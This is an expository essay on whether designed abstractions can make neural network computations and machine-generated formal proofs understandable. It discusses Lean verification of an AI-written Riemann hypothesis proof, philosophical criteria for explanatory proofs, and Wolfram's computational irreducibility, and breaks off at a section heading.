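# Can Designed Abstractions Make Neural Network Computations and Formal Proofs Understandable to People?

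## Checking a computation and understanding it

Computers now produce many results that people can confirm but cannot explain. A neural network recognises a face or answers a question by turning its input into a long series of numbers, and those numbers into an output. Proof-search software reaches a theorem through hundreds, sometimes millions, of intermediate statements. Nobody chose those numbers or statements for their meaning, and few of them match any idea that has a name. People tend to be unable to explain this intermediate computation, which is whatever a system produces between its input and its output. Mathematicians want an explanation of it so that they can learn from a proof. AI researchers also have a practical motive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review compiled by the research group Apollo Research, lists greater assurance about how AI systems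 behave among the benefits such an explanation could bring.

### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula arranged in layers of units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, feeds the next layer. The first layer receives the input as numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The last layer's numbers encode the answer.

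If a unit has two inputs, x and y, with weights 1 and −1, its activation is max(0, x − y), which can be described in ordinary English as how far x exceeds y. With weights of 0.83 and −0.41, the arithmetic is just as easy, but no ordinary phrase describes what the unit measures. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody chose them to be easy to describe.

The weights are set by training, in which a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve that score. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The score depends only on the output, so two networks that give the same answers get the same score, even if a person could follow only one of them. Ordinary training therefore does not favour readable steps. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains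 that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the behaviour that emerges, and that the result is "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

Mechanistic interpretability tries to decipher a neural network's computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the working assumptions of many researchers in the field: activations encode internal variables, or "features"; successive layers combine these features in "circuits"; and the circuits together carry out algorithms that a person could describe at some level. The last assumption matters most, because if it is false for some network, a researcher could map every connection in that network and still be unable to explain its computation to anyone.

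### What a formal proof is and how software checks it

A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary mathematical proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in. It starts from axioms, which are statements agreed on at the outset, and derives new statements from earlier ones using only fixed inference rules. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that one could in theory check such a proof by hand, but that the number of steps generally makes it a job for a computer.

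Stephen Wolfram's *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (2018) gives a small example of a proof. The only axiom is x · y = y · x, where the dot stands for an unspecified operation, and the only rule lets us replace one side of an equation with the other wherever it occurs. To prove that (d · c) · (b · a) equals (a · b) · (c · d), we rewrite d · c as c · d and b · a as a · b, then swap the two bracketed parts. Longer proofs use lemmas, which are intermediate statements that we prove once and then reuse.

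Finding the right sequence of rewritings can be very hard, because the number of possible sequences quickly becomes enormous. Checking a given sequence is routine, and mathematicians leave it to a proof assistant, software that people or machines use to write and check formal proofs. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count, so an author can cite a standard inequality instead of proving it.

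Lean translates what its user writes into a minimal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the result. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, explains that this design means nobody has to trust the elaborate tools built on top of the kernel. But the kernel can contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of bugs discovered in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers therefore advise running several independent checkers on the same proof, hoping that they do not share a flaw.

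Until recently, people wrote most formal proofs by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines. Automated provers can search for proofs for certain kinds of problem, but AI systems now do far more. In 11 days, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are experts in formal proof, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

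The kernel certifies the statement exactly as someone typed it, so a person still has to read that statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily the statement can be wrong. Its example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but ranges over the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. A mistyped statement that happened to be true would be more misleading, because Lean would accept a correct proof of it. The code can also prove less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026. In around 38 cases, by Xena's count, the code does not even state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

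### Sorting three numbers

A reader can have a correct result and a full record of the steps but still lack an explanation, even for a very small program. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents a program that sorts three numbers in 15 machine instructions, a counterexample to the claim that sorting them takes at least 17. The program is condensed below into seven lines, with places and table entries counted from 0.

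```
row A:   1 2 9 2 0 9 0 1
row B:   0 0 9 1 1 9 2 2
row C:   2 1 9 0 2 9 1 0

1.  let a, b, c be the three numbers as they stand
2.  let i be -1 if b < a, otherwise 0
3.  double i, and add 1 if c < b
4.  double i, and add 1 if c < a
5.  write a in the place named by entry i+4 of row A
6.  write b in the place named by entry i+4 of row B
7.  write c in the place named by entry i+4 of row C
```

We can verify the program by testing it once on each possible ordering of three numbers. There are 13 orderings, counting ties. Because the program only compares and moves the numbers, if it passes all 13 tests, it is correct for all positive whole numbers.

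We can also follow it step by step on the input 7, 3, 5. Since 3 is less than 7, i becomes −1. Since 5 is not less than 3, i becomes −2. Since 5 is less than 7, i becomes −3. Entry 1 of the rows is 2, 0, 1, so 7 goes to the last place, 3 to the first and 5 to the middle. Each step is easy to follow, but someone could trace all 13 cases this way without learning why the table has 9s in it or how to sort four numbers by the same method.

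The missing reason starts with the three pairs to compare, whose yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. Lines 2 to 4 turn the answers into a number from −4 to 3, a different one for each combination. Lines 5 to 7 add 4, which gives the position of a table entry, from 0 to 7. Each row of the table lists where one of a, b and c belongs for each combination. Two combinations can never occur, because if c is less than b and b is less than a, then c must be less than a. The 9s fill those two columns.

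Unlike the tracer, someone who has grasped this can predict that changing a 9 will have no effect, and that exchanging every 0 and 2 in the table will sort the numbers from largest to smallest. They can also extend the idea to four numbers, where six pairs give 64 combinations, so the table needs four rows of 64. Understanding here consists of abilities like restating why a result holds, predicting the effects of changes, and reusing the idea elsewhere.

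The explanation also left out most of the program, including where the machine keeps i and why it doubles that value. An abstraction is a description that drops detail but keeps what people need to reason about many cases. "Sort the list" is an abstraction that drops even more detail, since it covers lists of any length and every method of sorting them. Many programming languages offer sorting as a primitive, a basic named operation from which people build longer descriptions. In a computational language, designers choose the primitives so that people can also read a program as a statement of ideas. Wolfram has spent decades developing one such language, the Wolfram Language, and describes the work as finding and naming "lumps of computational work" that people often want.

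However, "sort the list" describes only a program's input and output. Neri's paper also contains a 14-instruction program that uses no table. It puts the first two numbers in order, swaps the larger of them with the third if the third is smaller, and repeats these steps until no swap is needed. "Sort the list" describes both programs perfectly, so to tell them apart we need terms for the steps in between, such as "look up each number's place" and "swap until nothing changes".

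Neri presumably had the reason in mind before writing the table. When a machine finds such a program by search, people have to look for a reason afterwards, and may not find one. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi, Zhernov and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system, AlphaDev, that assembled sorting programs instruction by instruction. Google DeepMind's *AlphaDev* code release includes tests that confirm the programs sort correctly. In one recurring fragment, the system saved an instruction by computing the smaller of two values, A and B, where the standard method takes the smallest of A, B and C. This works because an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, though it looks like a mistake until one notices that step. No person designed the shortcut, but it can be justified in one sentence using familiar terms. However,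 the fragment is tiny, and people already had the vocabulary to describe sorting.

A much larger case came from mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within about a day. Volunteers confirmed that the statement was the one experts had already vetted for mathlib, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Anyone can inspect any line, but reading them all at one line a second, without sleep, would take more than six months. The announcement expresses full confidence in the result and ends by looking forward to work that "will help explain the new ideas in this proof".

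### Wolfram's comparison

Wolfram had met the same situation much earlier, with a computer-generated proof about the foundations of logic that neither he nor anyone else has been able to explain. In the 2018 essay he compared the lemmas of that proof with the workings of a network that labels images. He suggested that such a network in effect plays Twenty Questions, drawing one distinction after another until only "boat" or "giraffe" is left. A few of the distinctions are recognisable, such as whether the image contains a lot of blue, but most are features of the world that people do not notice and have no words for. Wolfram called both the lemmas and the distinctions "waypoints", which an automated system uses to reach its result but people do not recognise. He thought that any waypoints that kept turning up might be worth naming and learning.

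People lack concepts for understanding both formal proofs and neural networks, but they have more to start from with a proof. A lemma is an exact statement with its own proof, and anyone can see which later steps rely on it. A distinction inside a network has no agreed boundary, so researchers must first decide which pattern of activations to count as one. Networks also usually lack anything like the kernel's check of a proof. Developers test a network on examples, which almost never cover every case the way the 13 patterns for three numbers do. So an explanation of a network may have to give people some of their confidence in its results, as well as the insight that an explanation adds to a proof already known to be correct.

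Wolfram's *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025) returns to the logic proof and adds an observation from his work on language design. He writes that designers have had great success in finding high-level terms for the inputs and outputs of computations, but much less for the "ongoing processes" in between, including the steps inside proofs. For example, "sort the list" describes the input and the result but not how the sorting is done.

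One question is whether a given computation has a short explanation that people can understand. Wolfram doubts that his own proof has one because of computational irreducibility, which means that the outcome of some processes cannot in general be found faster than by running them. Interpretability researchers who assume that neural networks carry out describable algorithms are betting that such explanations exist for networks.

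The other question is whether people can design the terms needed to state a short account where one exists. The history of algebra suggests that this can be the harder part. Wolfram gives the example of cubic equations, where the best way to find the real solutions uses complex numbers, even though the imaginary parts cancel at the end. Before anyone had defined complex numbers, a mathematician could have searched for that method indefinitely and wrongly concluded that it didn't exist. Failing to find an explanation in today's vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

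New vocabulary can also make an account look shorter than it is. Someone could coin a single word for an entire 17-million-line proof, and the explanation would then be one word long. Wolfram raises this possibility and answers that a real abstraction has to apply to many different examples. Readers also have to learn the new terms before the account can help them, and any measure of its length should include the time that takes.

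## When a proof counts as understood

Software accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain it, so the proof is a good test of what understanding a proof means. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several criteria, most of which were meant for far smaller proofs.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number, s, into another. Under the hypothesis, the real part of s is ½ wherever the function equals zero, apart from a well-known series of zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x.

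### A theorem without a paper

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, over about six weeks. His timeline, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 and ends on 16 November. Four days later Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files and no paper. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written. Only one of the files contained comments, according to Jay's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

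Alpöge said the paper was missing because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he admitted three days later that this figure was a joke, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. The announcement sketched the argument, but experts could not make sense of the sketch. One told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

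The formalization leaves very little room for error. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes recompiling every file and replaying it through Lean's kernel. A second, independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas on which the final theorems depend. Those theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used other checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

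A person still has to read the statements of the theorems, which take up about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests them by deleting one clause at a time. Deleting the clause that excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on makes the statement false, because zeta is zero at −2. The clause that excludes s = 1 has no effect, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the value mathlib assigns to zeta at 1, where it is normally undefined, happens to be nonzero.

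So people understand the statement well enough to predict what changes to it would do, but nobody can yet do the same for the proof as a whole. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### What the readable accounts cover

Mathematicians do know the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that experts understand well. The estimate shows that, over stretches of numbers as far out as one likes, a weighted sum over the primes up to x exceeds its expected value by at most a power of x barely above √x. A zero to the right of the ½ line would push the sum past that bound somewhere, so no such zero exists. Zeros near the line come in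 mirror-image pairs across it, so there are none to the left either.

The new ideas are in the estimate, which relies on a chain of about √x "theta lifts" and on advanced results from several parts of number theory. A theta lift is a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another.

The written accounts are less complete at this point. Rubinstein's guide, which he produced with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and written for readers trained in classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate, but reduces the estimate to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation and states explicitly that it does not derive the arithmetic bound it depends on. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, drafted by Claude, that states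 which steps it takes on trust.

A readable account can also fail to match the code. Torres (2026), in the round-up *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They show that the accompanying Lean proof does not match the written one. A reader could study the written proof closely and learn nothing about why the Lean proof works. Naskręcki's atlas guards against this by linking each step to particular lines of Lean.

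### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

Philosophers were arguing about computer proofs long before Lean existed. Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) proposed that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can confirm every step by reasoning alone. The essay responded to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Nineteenth-century mathematicians twice thought they had proved the theorem, but each proof was found to be wrong eleven years later, as Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues (2022) recount in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*.

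Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. They imagined the smallest map that needs five colours and listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in any such map. A computer then confirmed that a map containing any of these arrangements can be reduced to a smaller map whose four-colouring extends back to the original, so such a map cannot exist. No person could work through all the computer's cases. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on something like an experiment and had changed what they meant by a proof.

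Mathematicians largely accepted that change. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) observes that earlier technologies in effect moved standards of proof towards those of the natural sciences, where well-run experiments count alongside theory. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. This removed most of the remaining doubt about the computer's work but did not make the cases easier for a person to survey.

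Alpöge's original proof clearly fails Tymoczko's test, but for a different reason than Appel and Haken's. A reader of Appel and Haken knows the plan and what each case is for, and the part that nobody reads is repetitive. In the Riemann proof, the unread part includes the main idea. But the line count exaggerates how much of the mathematics is unfamiliar. By Jay's account, the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, or a little over a million lines. The rest builds tools for it, including many established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

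The shortened version of 25 November might even be surveyable. At one line a second, its 76,000 lines would take 21 hours to read, and specialists could divide them up and study them over a few months. But people can check every step of a surveyable proof for themselves and still not know why the theorem is true, just as someone can trace all 13 cases of the sorting program without seeing why its table works.

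### What makes a proof explanatory

Other philosophers have tried to distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that only convince. Mark Steiner argues in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978) that an explanatory proof depends visibly on a characteristic property of something in the theorem. If we replace that thing with a similar one, we can see from the proof how the result changes.

One proof that √2 is not a fraction counts prime factors. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, so both sides would contain the same number of 2s. But a square always contains an even number of 2s, so the count is even for a² and odd for 2b², a contradiction. The same argument works for √3 if we count 3s. It fails for √4, which is 2, because the 4 adds two 2s and both counts stay even. The proof therefore shows that the result depends on 2 having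 a prime factor that appears an odd number of times.

The Riemann proof passes part of this test. The same method covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of relatives of zeta. McBurnett reports that the company Axiom had extended it to further families within ten days, though that work still assumes three published theorems without formalizing them. An explanation in Steiner's sense should also show where the argument breaks down. The Davenport–Heilbronn function has the same kind of mirror symmetry as zeta, but it cannot be written as a product over the primes, and it has zeros off the line. Some step of the proof must therefore fail for it. The failure is probably in the estimate, where the primes enter, but a reader of the current accounts could not trace it in detail.

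The extension to new families also complicates the definition of understanding as the ability to restate, predict and reuse, because people and AI systems can evidently reuse a method before anyone can restate why it works.

In the 1980s, Philip Kitcher looked for explanation in mathematics as a whole instead of in single proofs. In his view, an argument explains a result when it follows a pattern that also yields many other results, so that people need fewer patterns to account for what they know. Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, contains a promising sign of such a pattern. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's proof for function fields, a parallel setting in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers and mathematicians settled the matching hypothesis long ago.

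Stepanov's method bounds the number of points by building a function that vanishes many times over at each of them. A function of limited degree can vanish only so often, so there cannot be too many points. Vanishing many times over has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, and Alpöge credits Claude with proposing the long chain of theta lifts to imitate it. If that description is right, one pattern accounts for both hypotheses, and specialists can compare the new proof with a familiar one. So far the description is only a hint about where to look, because nobody has written out the pattern and shown that it yields the estimate.

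### Digestion and canonicalization

William Thurston, a leading geometer, gave a more practical criterion in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He measured mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", a passage Tao (2026) quotes in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about its truth.

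Thurston had also proved theorems faster than others could absorb them. In the 1970s he proved so much about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the field, though he believed it still had plenty of good questions. By Thurston's measure, the Riemann proof matters for how it changes other people's thinking, and it is too early to tell how it will. Mathematicians are certainly interested, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture about it on 1 December.

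Tao, writing three months before the proof appeared, describes how a result becomes part of mathematics. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it, absorbing its ideas and using them in their own work. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts. The last stage is canonicalization, in which mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, connect it to its neighbours, and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". The textbooks then present the result in that form. Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage.

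These stages explain why fluent writing is not enough. Tao finds that AI-generated accounts often explain trivial points at length and rush through the new parts. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. Even a well-written account loses this information if it makes every step look equally easy.

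According to Torres, on the day of the release Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well digested they were. He put a readable proof about the Euler equations first, a readable but incomplete one about Navier–Stokes second, and the Riemann proof last. Tao expects AI to help least with canonicalization. The Riemann proof was rewritten within five days, largely by AI, which suggests that some of the groundwork may go faster than he expects. But digestion depends on how quickly people learn, and AI can produce new proofs in the meantime. Tao warns of "proof indigestion", in which verified proofs pile up faster than anyone can explain them.

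One remedy would be for universities to give good "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given to new proofs of open problems, as Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog.

### Whether an unexplained proof is a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede doubt that Alpöge's code should be called a "proof" at all. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they point out that for most of history, people could prove a theorem only if they grasped the ideas that make it true. Proofs were intelligible and mathematicians could share them, so a reader could check the argument personally and did not have to take anyone's word for the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI-written formal proofs should lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

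De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, which is awkward for this position. The usual explanation of why such proofs still establish anything is that someone could, in principle, turn them into complete formal proofs. If so, readable proofs approximate the ideal of a formal proof, and the Riemann code meets that ideal.

Intelligible proofs can also be wrong. Bayer and colleagues give the example of a theorem about complex functions that Noel Baker published in 1970. About fifty years later, Lasse Rempe-Gillen found that the proof was wrong and that its methods could not repair it. By then a series of papers depended on it, and some had reused the faulty step. Experts had read Baker's argument, shared it and found it convincing, but a proof checker would have rejected it.

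Many mathematicians therefore accept the certificate and treat understanding as work still to do. The Lean and Mathlib communities took this position when they certified the proof. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called a Lean certificate the strongest check available and expected that distilling the ideas would take years. In 1980, Paul Teller had similarly replied to Tymoczko that surveyability helps people tell whether they have a proof but is not part of what makes it one.

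This side has the better case on whether the theorem is true. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Rubinstein's checks from the published scripts, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for the result, although they do have to trust the checking software. Mathematicians can also now rely on the many theorems that others had proved only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

De Toffoli and Duede are more persuasive about what a proof is for. Efim Zelmanov, a Fields medalist and one of Bayer's co-authors, writes that if a computer declared a proof correct but he could see no big ideas in it, he would probably go on thinking about the problem as if nothing had happened. Tao takes a middle position: if nobody can explain a proof properly, mathematicians should regard it as unfinished, even after a computer has checked it. On this view the theorem stands, but its authors still have to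 explain the proof. This also avoids a difficulty with the stricter definition, under which the same code would become a proof only once somebody understood it.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers began trying to shorten the code almost immediately by deleting parts the final theorems don't use. Jay reports that one project could remove at most about 8% and never got the reduced version to compile. According to Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, the wider Lean community had cut about a fifth by 26 November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the argument instead. Their compact edition is about 230 times shorter than the original, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same five theorems.

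So most of the original length came from how Alpöge and Claude had written the argument, and very little came from the difficulty of the theorem. Alpöge had bet that most of the material would prove unnecessary. The 17 million lines were a first draft, and their length didn't show that the proof was beyond human understanding.

Sernau's team also released a readable edition, with documentation and a reader's guide. It has about 300,000 lines of code, roughly four times as many as the compact edition. The same people rewrote the same argument both ways at the same time, and they needed more lines to make it clearer. For instance, Lean authors can often save lines by telling the software to find a routine argument itself, which leaves less of the reasoning on the page for a reader to follow.

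The shorter code has still helped people who want to explain the proof. It is much easier to experiment with because it compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. Rubinstein has followed the 265-page guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and Holtz's derivation also draws on Sernau's simplification.

Progress then slowed. Volunteers merged more than 2,000 further changes in the two days after the rewrite, but the readable edition stayed at about 480,000 lines, counting comments and blanks, and the number of definitions and lemmas behind the final theorem fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who was working on a shorter proof at the time, thinks small edits have reached their limit and the next reduction needs a bigger step. Alpöge expects that step to come from better concepts. He takes real difficulty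 as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment" (quoted by McBurnett). The compact edition's 76,000 lines don't show whether he is right. They only put an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof, which could be one page long or nearly as long as that edition.

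## The argument that some computations have no short explanation

People searching for a much shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis assume that one exists. Wolfram argues that many computations have no short explanation, and that trained networks and many machine-made proofs are probably among them. He starts with a far simpler kind of system.

### Two cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update their colours at each step by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, every cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered 0 to 255.

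Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A solid block of black cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, so we can work out that a block of 1,000 will be gone after 500 steps without running the automaton.

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell copies its left neighbour's colour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. From a single black cell, the first four steps look like this:

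```
step 0   . . . . # . . . .
step 1   . . . # # # . . .
step 2   . . # # . . # . .
step 3   . # # . # # # # .
step 4   # # . . # . . . #
```

At step 2, for example, the middle cell turns white because it and its left neighbour were both black. Some of the pattern is easy to predict. It grows by one cell at each end, and both end cells are always black, so after a million steps it is 2,000,001 cells wide. But this reasoning doesn't give the colour of the middle cell, which is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white in the first eight rows and continues with no evident regularity. The obvious way to find its millionth colour is to work out a million rows.

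A process is computationally irreducible if there is no substantially faster way to find its outcome than to run every step. Wolfram hypothesised, from numerical experiments, that most rules with random-looking or complex behaviour are irreducible, but proofs are rare. Israeli and Goldenfeld's 2004 paper *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* mentions only one known proof among the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, for rule 110. With a suitable starting row, rule 110 can perform any computation a computer can, so a general shortcut for it would also be a shortcut for every other computation.

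### From automata to networks and proofs

One of the argument's four premises is that sophisticated computation is common. In the early 1980s, Wolfram ran all 256 elementary cellular automaton rules expecting simple behaviour, but found that rule 30 produced a complex pattern. After finding similar complexity in many other systems, he proposed that nearly all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. He called this the Principle of Computational Equivalence.

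Such processes also have no general shortcut. Predicting a system requires computation too, and jumping ahead reliably would require a more sophisticated computation than the system's own, which the principle rules out. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes an attempt to find a shortcut using a neural network with 59 layers and some 800,000 adjustable numbers, trained on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour. The network continued the simple parts of new examples correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. A better network might do more, so the experiment illustrates this premise but is only weak evidence for it.

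Wolfram next treats a narrative as a kind of shortcut. In his view, someone who understands an automaton can reason about it at a higher level than tracing its rows, and can "tell a story" about it that other people follow. A story leaves out most of the steps, so on this view people can tell one only where the steps can be skipped.

Finally, Wolfram takes trained networks and machine-made proofs to be fairly typical computations. Neither training nor automated proof search favours steps that a person could summarise. He therefore concludes that these computations will generally have no narrative explanation.

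The move from shortcuts to narratives is the weakest of these. A child can learn why long multiplication works and still have to do the multiplication to get an answer. The explanation of the three-number sorting program likewise shortens the argument that the output will always be in order, but it doesn't produce a sorted list any faster than the program does. A process can therefore be irreducible, meaning that nobody can get its output without running it, and still have a short explanation of why its output always has a certain property. To rule out that kind of explanation, Wolfram would have to show that there is no short argument for the property itself.

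### Wolfram's minimal models

Experiments can partly test whether training produces typical computations. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram studied learning systems small enough to draw in full. He started with an ordinary network that computes a simple function with a few jumps, and cut its connections until each unit took input from at most two others. The network could still learn the function. He could display every activation in one picture, but the picture didn't make the network's method any clearer.

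He then removed the weights. In what he calls a rule array, black and white cells change step by step as in an automaton, but each cell at each step can follow either of two rules, such as rules 4 and 146. Training adjusts the choice of rule instead of weights. A program switches the rule at one randomly chosen place, keeps the switch unless the result gets worse, and repeats.

One task was to make the pattern from a single black cell die out after exactly 50 steps. Random switching easily produced solutions, which differed from run to run. Another task was to compute the same function as the network. The position of one black cell represented the input and, later, the output. After 50,000 attempted switches, the array came close to computing the function.

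Wolfram could trace every cell in these arrays, but in most of them he saw no parts with a recognisable function. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of shaping bricks to a plan, so the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is which stones were available.

Some of Wolfram's other results are more encouraging. The 50-step task has a solution that anyone can understand, which uses the second rule at a single well-chosen place, but random switching normally misses it. So the lack of an explanation was a feature of the solutions that training found, not of the task. Wolfram also used a logical formula to build an array by hand that computes rule 30's update. A reader who has the formula can see what each part does, but the array is considerably larger than the ones that random switching found.

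The training method also mattered. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the single most helpful switch, he got a slow but "mechanical" solution to a lifetime task. This method is closer than random switching to how developers train real networks, since they also follow the direction of steepest improvement. But it almost always got stuck when the task was to learn the function.

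A computation can also look complicated without being irreducible. Wolfram inferred irreducibility mainly from the pictures, and he did not prove it for any of the trained rule arrays. *Can AI Solve Science?* itself includes a cloud of points that looks random until someone rotates it to the right angle and the points line up in stripes. The rule arrays are good evidence that training can succeed without producing an obvious mechanism, but much weaker evidence that no mechanism exists.

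### What counting and Gödel's results establish

Wolfram calls it a basic fact that almost no possible theorems have short proofs, at least in any one way of writing proofs. This is because each proof ends in one theorem, so theorems with short proofs cannot outnumber short proofs.

Suppose we write in an alphabet of 100 symbols and call a proof short if it has at most 1,000 symbols. There are roughly 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, texts of that length. There are 10²²⁰⁰ statements of 1,100 symbols. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of these statements is a theorem, there are 10²¹⁰⁰ theorems, and at most about one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them can have a short proof.

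But the counting argument works only because the theorems are longer than the proofs. There are 10²⁰⁰ statements of 100 symbols, so the 10²⁰⁰⁰ short texts could easily include a proof of every true one. Mathematicians mostly care about theorems they can state briefly. The theorem about Wolfram's logic axiom fits on one line and the Riemann theorems take about twenty lines, so counting gives no reason to expect that either needs a long proof.

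Wolfram points out that Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem implies that provable statements can require arbitrarily long proofs. If a formula gave an upper limit on the length of a provable statement's shortest proof, based on the length of the statement, a computer could settle whether any statement of arithmetic has a proof by checking every text up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for all statements, so no such formula exists. For any limit we propose, such as 2ⁿ symbols for a statement of n symbols, some theorem's shortest proof is longer.

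However, Gödel stated in 1936 that some theorems of arithmetic have much shorter proofs in a stronger system, one that can refer to sets of numbers as well as to numbers. The reduction can exceed any limit that a computer could calculate in advance. So even a theorem's shortest proof may be long only because of the axioms and concepts available, and new ones might allow a shorter proof.

These results show that some theorems have only long proofs, but they don't identify which ones, and guessing is risky. In 2018, for example, Wolfram wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if many famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, were in effect undecidable, meaning that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute them. The Lean proof has since ruled this out for the Riemann hypothesis, but that doesn't settle whether people can explain the proof. By 2025 Wolfram was also considering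 that someone might prove the hypothesis in a form nobody understood, and he expected mathematicians to use the result anyway.

### Coarse descriptions of complicated automata

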